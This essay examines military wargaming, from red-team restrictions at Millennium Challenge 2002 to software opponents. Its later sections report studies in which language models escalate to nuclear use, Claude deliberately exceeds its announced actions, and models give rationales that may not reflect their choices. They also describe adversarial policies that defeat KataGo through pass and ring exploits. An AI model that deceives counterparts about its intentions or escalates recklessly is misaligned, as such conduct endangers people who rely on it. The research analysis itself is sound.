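A reporter at the September briefing cited Van Riper as saying that cruise missiles caused most of the losses in the strike. Van Riper wrote in his own report that the small boats, the fishing fleet, the pirates and the captured freighters "had minimal effects". Red launched some of its missiles from ordinary-looking ships and hid its preparations by simple means, but the missiles were modern weapons. Many retellings nevertheless present the strike as a victory for low-tech warfare, with speedboats and fishing vessels sinking a modern fleet.

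Sources also disagree on the number of ships. Zenko gives 19, while a Guardian article quoted in a comment on Fabius Maximus gives 16. The expert listed some ships as out of action rather than sunk. Control let four losses stand and did not refloat those ships.

The exercise ran until 15 August, although an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times claims that officials halted it after three or four days. The piece also claims that the command wrote it up as a vindication. Kernan told reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward and that operational net assessment was not one of them, but Zenko says other officials claimed that the exercise had validated everything. The piece's further claim that the United States invaded Iraq on that basis can hardly be right, because Zenko notes that planners were already refining a plan to remove Saddam Hussein that summer.

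Even Van Riper's resignation is in dispute. A spokesman quoted in Life During Wartime's *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002) said the command had no record of his quitting. In Zenko's version, Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise but stayed for the remaining 17 days as an adviser, which would explain both accounts.

Faults in the simulation are the most serious challenge to the popular account. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. Kernan said nobody had thought of this until the ships appeared in full view of Red's shore, which was about when Red attacked. The Navy protested that it would have fought from over the horizon. The software also made the ships' automatic defences fire on civilian aircraft and shipping, so the controllers had switched some of those defences off.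 The expert's recount corrected for only one fault in Blue's defences, so it doesn't show how many ships would have survived in a fair test.

Other faults helped Blue. Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors of one type than the United States would have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success against ballistic missiles. The software also did not model a system that Red used to protect its best anti-aircraft missiles, so bombs destroyed those missiles more easily.

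The strike therefore shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how a carrier group would fare in the Gulf. Blue's failure to anticipate it is better evidence. The position of the ships and the state of their defences can't explain why Blue's staff ignored a warning in its own intelligence summary twelve days before the ultimatum expired. When a reporter asked whether the Navy hadn't said it wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters, Cash blamed the modelling, but then asked the same question about the staff.

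### Why sponsors restrict their own red teams

Even an honest sponsor can end up with a scripted exercise. Suppose an exercise has ten trials in a row, and each can begin only if Blue survived the previous one. If a strong red team has a 20% chance of stopping Blue in each trial, the sponsor will hold (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/0.2, or about 4.5, trials on average, and has only a 13% chance of reaching the tenth. With a weak red team that stops Blue 2% of the time, the average is about 9.1. Because the sponsor has paid for all ten trials, and troops and aircraft are waiting for the later ones, every improvement in the red team makes the exercise look worse organised.

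The person in charge then has to weigh a visible harm against one that is not yet visible. If the landing is canceled, thousands of troops have wasted their time and Congress will ask why. If it goes ahead against an enemy whose radars are switched off, everyone gets some practice, but the harm comes later, when someone relies on the result. Weather forecasters never face this choice, because storms do not deliberately disrupt the testing of forecasts.

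Red can also exploit the exercise's schedule. Kernan called Van Riper "a pretty slick fellow" who knew exactly when Blue would have to do certain things. If Red times its attack around when the transport aircraft are booked, it has found a weakness in the exercise rather than in the plan. Control may be right to block such a move, but the same power lets it block a move that exposes a real weakness, and controllers working to a deadline may find the two hard to tell apart.

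The command's behaviour before Millennium Challenge suggests that scheduling was not the only cause. In a simulation the year before, Zenko reports, the controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. A different ruling would not have kept any live troops waiting. The command then told Congress that the exercise supported its concepts.

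### Protecting a red team

Most of the advice from this experience aims to let Red win without disrupting the schedule. Sandoz had already recommended using red teams from the start of a concept's development, so that they could attack it on paper before anyone scheduled aircraft for an exercise. Cash agreed that red-teaming should start the day someone first writes an idea down. He distinguished it from playing the opposing force, and complained that Van Riper treated the two as the same. But attacking a concept on paper can't replace free play, because Blue's staff failed in a way that appeared only when someone was trying to surprise them. Ted Gold, Sandoz's director, warned in a foreword that meeting the toughest possible opponent too early can kill a good idea.

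Kernan preferred to test concepts in simulation, where the controllers can easily stop after a defeat, reset the pieces and try again. Live troops could then practise the landing separately, without it having to count as a test. If each of the ten trials in the example started from a fresh position, the sponsor would get all ten results, including the defeats. Kernan also told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that such an exercise needs proper resources and that the Pentagon must be willing to cancel it if priorities change.

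Independence is harder to arrange. Red's chief of staff could not easily ignore an order from his real-life boss, whatever the rules on free play. If the red team's members worked for someone else, such an order would at least be visible. The people who judge the results need independence too. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, claim that independent analysts had recommended scrapping all three of the concepts they discuss, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own people. Both writers worked on red teams connected with the exercise, so they are hardly neutral, but any sponsor with a budget to defend would recognise the temptation they describe.

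When a sponsor has to restrict Red, it can still record the restrictions. Van Riper's report is a useful model because it lists what Red could not do, why, and which conclusions each restriction undermines. A reader with such a list can accept what the exercise showed about communications on board an aircraft, which hardly depended on Red, and disregard what it showed about landing on a defended coast.

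The evidence that these practices work is thin and comes mostly from participants. B. B. Bell, the general who commanded Blue, told Zenko that the defeat was a "eureka" moment, and estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. This shows that the experience persuaded him, but not that his later plans were better. Zenko concludes that the exercise was highly useful because it exposed how unrealistic the concepts were. The command's decision to hold back operational net assessment is consistent with that view, though the method had other problems that might have delayed it.

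Better evidence would be difficult to collect. When a red team finds a flaw and the staff corrects it, nobody learns whether the original plan would have failed. Experimenters could plant known flaws in practice plans and compare how many a red team finds with how many ordinary reviewers find. That would measure how well the red team finds weaknesses the experimenters had already thought of, but a red team is most valuable for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

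## Software that stands in for a human opponent

Even a well-protected red team is expensive, and it can usually play a plan only once. A program could attack the same harbour ten thousand times overnight without keeping any transport aircraft waiting. Interest in the idea has grown quickly. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) reviews 100 works from 2020 to 2025 on artificial intelligence in wargames. The naval staff would need to know whether a program playing the enemy behaves as the enemy commander would.

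Suppose the commander has made 30% of his raids at night. A program that attacks at night 30% of the time matches his record, but the staff wants to know what he will do after they install searchlights. The program can help only if searchlights change its behaviour in the same way they change his. The staff can check the 30% figure against past raids, but they can't check the predicted change until they install the searchlights and see how he responds.

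### Opponents written by programmers

The oldest method is to write down in advance what the enemy will do. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes how this works in agent-based models, where every ship, aircraft and missile battery follows its own rules. Programmers have to specify how each enemy platform behaves in virtually every encounter it could have with American forces. Many of these rules are guesses, and the errors compound over thousands of platforms and several days of fighting. If a battle depended on 20 rules, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 36% (0.95²⁰).

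A scripted opponent can still react. Its rules might make it attack from the west whenever the destroyers move east. But it can react only in ways its programmers thought of, and players who meet it often enough will work out the rules. Compton and colleagues in the Naval War College's wargaming department warn that players then concentrate on beating the machine, and that commanders may even change real war plans to defeat the simulated enemy.

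### Programs fitted to human choices

A program can also learn from data on what people have done. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They generated 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. They then trained a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Given a game's eight payoffs, the network predicted what share of people would choose each option.

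Zhu and colleagues compared the network with older theories of how people play. Suppose option A pays a player 20 points whatever his opponent does, while option B pays him 40 if she chooses C and 5 if she chooses D. D always pays her more than C, so the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts that she will choose D and that everyone in his position will choose A. But a player who thinks only one step ahead may treat her choice as a coin toss and prefer B, which would then pay 22.5 points on average.

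People also make mistakes, especially when two options look almost equally good. The older theories describe this with a formula for the probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*η* × [value of A − value of B]))

The larger *η* is, the fewer mistakes people make. If *η* is 0.2, about 38% of one-step thinkers will choose A in this game. If choosing B earned 60 points instead of 40 when the other player chose C, B's average value would rise to 32.5 and only about 8% would choose A.

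To compare the theories, Zhu and colleagues gave random guessing a score of 0% and the neural network a score of 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model that combined one-step thinking, mistakes and a dislike of risk scored 82%, using the same rate of mistakes for every game. When Zhu and colleagues let neural networks set this rate for each game, along with people's beliefs about each other's mistakes and the number of steps they thought ahead, the score rose to 97%. People were much better at finding their best option in some games than in others, which the older theories had ignored.

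The network predicts how a crowd will behave, so these scores don't mean that it predicted every choice correctly. Even if it correctly predicts that 70% of people will choose A, anyone who uses it to guess what one person will do will still be wrong 30% of the time. This matters to the naval staff because they need to predict what one commander will do.

The network generalized to games it had not seen. In their preprint, Zhu and colleagues report training it on 80% of the games, using another 10% to decide when to stop training, and testing it on the rest, with ten random splits. But all the games came from the same generator, and nobody could win more than fifty cents. A follow-up experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people tested a measure of how complicated each game was, not the network's accuracy. The measure's correlations with how long people took and how unsure they felt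 were 0.23 and 0.24, so it explained only about 5% to 6% of the variation in each.

The experiment also removed most of what makes an opponent adaptive. Each person faced a new game and a new opponent every time and learned no results until the end, so nobody could react to an earlier move, build up a false reputation or learn from a loss. Zhu and colleagues designed it this way to study first choices. They also left out every game that has no equilibrium in fixed choices, such as matching pennies, and these are the games in which a player most needs to be unpredictable. The study shows that software can predict how crowds approach simple, unfamiliar games, but it has little bearing on opponents who adapt. Zhu and colleagues caution that in real life outcomes, intentions and strategies can all be ambiguous.

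### Language models told to play a role

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. If a user prompts it to play a head of state in a crisis, it can write out what such a leader might think and then choose an action. It can do this without rules for how the enemy behaves or data on past choices in the same game.

Matlin and colleagues sort wargames by whether players can propose any move they like and whether adjudicators can rule freely. Older software did best when fixed rules governed both, as in chess. Software couldn't practically handle games that leave both open until language models arrived, and few researchers have tried to automate them. The studies below all gave the models a menu of actions, so, like Green's experiments with human role-players, they can't show whether a player would think of an unlisted move.

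Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models played a 14-day crisis, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. No human players faced the same crisis, so the study can't show whether people would have escalated less.

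The same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with experience in the military, government, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to recommend a response. Teams could choose from 21 actions across the two moves.

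Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game. In each run, a single model wrote an imaginary discussion among six advisers and then gave their decisions. Lamparth and colleagues simulated 80 games for each version of the set-up.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (of 21) chosen about as often as by humans | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
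| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The newer models matched the humans on fewer actions. The matches are weak evidence, because a match means only that a statistical test found no difference, and 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. GPT-3.5 matched most often but was also the quickest of the three to fire on the Chinese vessels. It fired more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. The top priority was to protect American lives, which may have outweighed avoiding escalation.

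The models did better when Lamparth and colleagues changed the situation, a test closer to what a planner needs. The human teams' decisions depended on whether China was trying to escalate, but not measurably on the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training.

But the models in this experiment stood in for American advisers, and China's behaviour came from a script. Even perfect agreement between the models and the human participants would have shown only that the models could replace American experts, who may be wrong about how Chinese leaders would act. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their participants leaned towards the American perspective.

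### Simulated people who are too alike

The simulated discussions were less convincing than the decisions. The advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Changing the advisers' age, gender or profession made no significant difference to any of the models' decisions. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, also made no significant difference.

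A program can match human opponents on average and still predict a particular opponent badly. Suppose that one commander in ten is reckless and attacks in 90% of crises, while the others attack in 2%. A program that imitates the average commander attacks in 10.8% of crises, which matches the overall record. Now suppose the enemy has attacked once. He is probably reckless, and the chance that he will attack in the next crisis is about 75%, but the program's chance of attacking is still 10.8%.

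The last two rows of the table show a similar test. Human teams that had begun with restraint were 29 percentage points less likely to be aggressive in the second move than teams that had begun aggressively. The difference was 26 points for GPT-4, but only 13 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, but the results fit the impression that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each produced teams that were too similar.

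Lamparth and colleagues cite mixed results from other attempts to simulate people. Language models have imitated the survey answers of different demographic groups with some success, but have differed significantly from people on psychological tests. A model that reproduces a group's average answer may still predict individual members' answers poorly. Lamparth and colleagues expect more capable models to write better discussions, and suggest that training a separate model for each player might make the players differ more. That would need far more computing, and they doubt it would make the models' strategic preferences predictable.

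### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Two years later, Payne (2026) tested much more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the early Cold War, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move and announced what they meant to do. They then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had taken the action knew it was accidental.

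These opponents could adapt in ways that the players in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could not. When Claude's actions were at the bottom of the scale, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than announced 70% of the time at the middle levels and 60% of the time at the highest. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adjust. Claude's behavior resembles Axelrod's advice to save a deception until the stakes are high enough.

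GPT-5.2 changed even more, depending on whether the scenario had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% of games | Every game |
| Typical peak on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack) |

GPT-5.2's opponents repeatedly expected it to show restraint because it had done so before. In one 12-turn game, Claude needed a lead of 5 to win outright and had 3.98 by turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a demonstration of nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the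 scenarios, because no scenario was played both with and without a deadline.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident. Eight of the available actions offered something to the other side, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

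Real leaders do concede, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the taboo against nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks because it has never faced enough pressure. Another possible explanation is the rules of the game. Whichever side took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger, so a player who wanted to win had a strong reason not to concede. Human players might also have learned not to concede, especially since, as Rubel observed, players take risks that real commanders avoid. Payne had no human players, so his results can't show which explanation is right.

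Payne, an expert, considers Claude's handling of escalation similar to sophisticated human behaviour in a crisis, but nobody has measured the similarity. Green compared his role-players' choices with what the real parties had decided, but none of these wargame studies did so for the models' choices. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

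### When the wording changes the enemy

Language models are less dependable than weather models, whose forecasts do not depend on the wording of a manual. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which language models made different decisions in a simulated crisis when researchers reworded the instructions or ran the same simulation again. The benchmark therefore repeats each question, shuffles the order of the answers and adds sentences that frame the same scenario differently.

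Some variation between runs is realistic, since human teams also play the same game differently on different days. Variation is a problem when its cause is unrelated to the enemy. If a simulated commander attacks because someone wrote "vessel" instead of "ship", the staff learns nothing about the real commander.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), whose full title ends with advice to ask in Japanese, tests how language affects the moves that models choose. Two fictional countries compete for a resource called oranium, and only one has nuclear weapons. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (destroy the other country). Each of nine models receives the same history of play in different languages and then chooses a move in the tenth round, so any difference in a model's move must come from the language.

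The researchers also found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The game framing makes the experiment possible, but it also makes the results harder to use, because the models' behaviour may depend on being told that the crisis is a game, and a leader in a real crisis would have no such reassurance.

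### Software as the umpire

Software can also take over adjudication. Compton and colleagues object that people tend to accept a computer's ruling without question (automation bias). If an umpire rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, players can ask why and argue with the answer, but a program's ruling may depend on assumptions buried deep in its code.

Suppose a program calculates that a navy's destroyers will stop 73.4% of the attacking boats. An umpire might have said "about three in four, if they come straight at us", and a player could then have asked what would happen if they didn't. The program may make the same assumption, but the naval staff are less likely to look for it because such a precise figure looks like a measurement.

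Compton and colleagues had a position to defend, because they were answering critics who call their department's methods outdated. Human umpires also make hidden assumptions, as Control's staff did at Millennium Challenge when they misjudged how Red would communicate. Outsiders can at least search ordinary software for mistakes if they have the code.

A language model offers less to inspect. It can give a fluent reason for any ruling, but that reason may not be what produced the ruling. Payne tried to limit this problem by having the models write their assessments and forecasts before they chose their actions. Even so, in games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little to improve it.

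Compton and colleagues see a place for software where physics matters more than the enemy's decisions. A program can work out faster than an umpire which radars and satellites would detect which ships. Before a game, analysts can simulate common engagements, such as a submarine crossing a minefield, and give the umpires a range of likely results. After the game, AI tools could help sort through the players' notes and orders. In all these uses, a person still makes the final judgment.

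### What thousands of runs can show

Software can play game after game without tiring or needing overtime pay. Payne argues that language models could play thousands of games across many kinds of crisis, producing data that would otherwise take decades to gather or cost too much. Lamparth and colleagues expect governments to want software that can test more ways of deterring an attack than human players have time for.

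These advantages are greatest when the staff is looking for flaws. It could test 200 arrangements of its destroyers 50 times each, for 10,000 games, and hand the ten worst defeats to a human red team. The staff can check any flaw the program finds, as it can in a game against people, even if the program doesn't think like the enemy.

To estimate how likely an attack is, the staff needs a program that behaves like the enemy. Payne proposes calibration, which means checking where a model's reasoning follows human patterns and where it departs from them. This is worthwhile, but it depends on recorded human behaviour, and there is no record of how leaders behave after a first nuclear strike in a war between great powers. Language models are also trained on many accounts of past crises, so a model that reproduces one may be drawing on memorized text.

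Payne's games show how badly a calibrated model could fail. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without deadlines, but used them every time in games with deadlines. An analyst who had watched only the games without deadlines would have thought it a cautious opponent. Researchers found the difference because they could run both kinds of game, but a staff can't put the real commander through a crisis in advance to see whether he changes too.

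Payne used publicly available models. If the naval staff also uses one, the commander can run the same simulation, see what the model predicts he will do, and choose something else.

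## Playing well without predicting the opponent

The commander gains nothing by running the staff's model if the staff's choice doesn't depend on a model of him. The coin-flipper in matching pennies broke even on average against any opponent without predicting anything. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, each side has a way to play, possibly random, that guarantees it at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. If real conflicts were like such games, a planner could ignore most of the difficulty described so far.

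### The minimax theorem

Suppose the naval staff has enough ships to guard only one side of the harbour. An attack on the guarded side fails. An attack on the unguarded side does $12 million of damage if it is the east side, which holds the fuel depot, and $4 million if it is the west side.

| Damage in $ million | Commander attacks east | Commander attacks west |
|---|---|---|
| Staff guards east | 0 | 4 |
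| Staff guards west | 12 | 0 |

If the staff always guards the east, a commander who knows this attacks the west and inflicts a loss of 4. If it always guards the west, he attacks the east and inflicts a loss of 12. The staff's best fixed choice is therefore to guard the east, which limits its loss to at most 4.

The staff can improve its guarantee by randomising. If it guards the east with probability *p*, an attack on the east does 12(1 − *p*) damage on average and an attack on the west does 4*p*. Both equal 3 when *p* is ¾. The commander then can't do more than 3 on average, even if he knows the staff's odds, as long as he can't see where the ships are on the day.

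He can also guarantee an average of 3 in damage. If he attacks the east a quarter of the time and the west the rest of the time, he does ¾ × 4 = 3 when the staff guards the east and ¼ × 12 = 3 when it guards the west. He mostly attacks the west, the less valuable side, because the staff mostly guards the east.

Let *q* be the probability that he attacks the east, and D(*p*, *q*) the average damage. The minimax theorem says that

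min over *p* of max over *q* of D(*p*, *q*) = max over *q* of min over *p* of D(*p*, *q*)

On the left, the staff announces its odds first and the commander picks his best reply. On the right, the commander announces first. The order matters with fixed choices, since the damage is 4 if the staff announces first and 0 if the commander does. With mixed strategies the damage is 3 either way, and this number is called the value of the game. In larger games, *p* and *q* become lists with one probability for each strategy, and the theorem still holds.

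The value also lets us measure how safe a strategy is. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses than equilibrium play would when the opponent plays the best response to it. Guarding the east ¾ of the time has an exploitability of zero. Always guarding the west has an exploitability of 12 − 3 = 9. Tossing a fair coin had an exploitability of zero in matching pennies, but here it loses 6 to a commander who always attacks the east, so its exploitability is 3.

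### What the guarantee costs

Now suppose the commander has attacked the west in nine raids out of ten. The safe strategy still loses 3 on average, because it loses the same amount whichever side he attacks. If the staff always guarded the west and he kept to his habit, it would lose only 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 on average. But if he noticed, he would switch to the east, and the staff would lose 12 every time. If the staff thinks the habit will last with probability *t*, and otherwise expects him to switch, guarding the west loses 1.2*t* + 12(1 − *t*) on average, which is less than 3 only if *t* is above about 83%.

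Cautious play can still profit from some mistakes. Suppose the commander could also shell an old lighthouse, doing $1 million of damage wherever the ships are. Each time he does this against the safe strategy, he does $2 million less damage than he could have. The staff benefits without predicting the mistake or changing its odds. A complicated game offers many such mistakes, so a program that doesn't predict its opponents can still beat them by a wide margin, though it will usually win less from a weak player than a program that learns that player's habits.

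### Self-play

Solving the harbour game takes a few lines of algebra, but poker has far too many situations for that. Programmers use self-play instead, in which a program plays both sides and adjusts its strategy based on the results.

One way to adjust is to track regret, meaning how much better each fixed choice would have done so far. Suppose that in 40 simulated raids, 11 on the east and 29 on the west, the staff has lost 140. Always guarding the east would have lost 29 × 4 = 116, and always guarding the west would have lost 11 × 12 = 132. The regrets are 24 and 8, so the program next guards the east with probability 24/(24 + 8) = 75%. If the program playing the commander does the same and both continue, their average strategies over all the rounds approach an equilibrium. Their current strategies may keep circling it, as the learners in Sato and colleagues' simulations did, so the programmers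 need to keep the average.

Counterfactual regret minimization extends this bookkeeping to every decision in a game with hidden information, such as whether to bluff with a particular hand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a method that can beat professional poker players, with Libratus as the example. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used Libratus to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker, then extended self-play to six-player poker with Pluribus.

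According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), self-play could solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. Nobody has enough for a game as large as Go, which has about 10^172 positions. So programmers train a neural network to choose good moves in positions it has never seen, and hope that the resulting strategy is close to an equilibrium.

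### A bad player who beats a superhuman one

Wang and colleagues tested that hope on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned by self-play, and before each move it searches ahead by visiting possible future positions. With 4,096 of these "visits" per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

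Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to find which moves it favoured. It therefore had an accurate simulation of an unchanging opponent, which the naval staff lacks.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

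When they repeated the attack on this repaired version, the new adversary found a deeper weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until about one move before it loses the whole ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

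The adversary is otherwise a poor player that loses to human amateurs. A ranking by strength can't describe this, since the amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. If each side plays black equally often, perfect play guarantees at least half the points, so the adversary's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Nobody can calculate the exact figure in a game as large as Go, because that would require finding the best response to KataGo among all possible strategies.

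People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server under normal conditions, and beat it even after giving it a head start of nine stones. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reports that he won 14 of 15 games. Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times, but a professional with a nine-stone head start would practically never lose to anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before a program searching specifically for weaknesses found it.

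### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. Within months, the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again after KataGo had practised more, along with two repairs of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained ring attackers won.

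| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| With a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

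The attackers had different amounts of training and the programs searched to different depths, so the rates don't measure steady progress or decline. But every repaired program still lost often to an opponent that a beginner could learn to beat. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

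In each of the nine rounds of repair, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, given enough search. The next adversary changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. KataGo had learned to resist particular rings, whereas a human would see them all as the same trick and find them equally easy to stop. The staff would have the same problem if it drilled against nine versions of a night raid and then met a tenth.

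The repairs did increase the computing power needed for an attack. One new adversary, which used less than 5% of the computing power spent on its victim, won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The main obstacle was finding them, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to look for situations in which a trained program plays badly, and it doesn't require training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack, or training it against a varied population instead of copies of itself.

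KataGo is still strong in ordinary games. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time when he played it in an official match in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Live in the Future, a little-known website, reports that he won 2–1. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an earlier KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. Playing well against normal opponents and limiting losses to the worst possible one are separate problems, and self-play had mostly solved only the first.

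### When thousands of people look for a weakness

The attackers in Go could train against a private copy of the program. When OpenAI opened its program OpenAI Five to the public in April 2019, people had only a few days of ordinary play to find a weakness. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and it had just beaten the world champions 2–0.

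*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. This trains the latest strategy rather than an average of all of them, so the regret method's guarantee doesn't carry over. OpenAI Five defeated the world champions but still left plenty of room for stronger play, since a second network that OpenAI later trained from scratch beat it in over 98% of games.

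OpenAI already had a reason for caution, because players had found ways to beat its earlier program for one-on-one Dota. In 2017 that program had beaten the professional Sumail 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament played over 1,000 games against it, trying anything they could think of, and found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player got the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each side to chase him around the map. With dozens of them following him instead of fighting, the program's tower eventually fell. The program had practised against copies of itself, and nothing in that practice encouraged this tactic.

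The 2019 program held up much better. Over four days it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That includes 3,140 games the humans abandoned, often because they were losing. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The 42 games it lost were won by 29 different teams.

The victories were not spread evenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them and three others won three in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of seeing even one three-game streak would have been at most about 1 in 700. The successful teams must have been much better than the rest or have found something that worked repeatedly.

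Both were probably true. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that most of the winning players held the game's highest rank. They also shared what they learned. Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as saying in an interview that people won by exploiting every weakness, including the few parts that programmers had scripted by hand. He said they slowly built up resources and would "never engage Five in a fair fight". OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains, so a method that worked once could work again.

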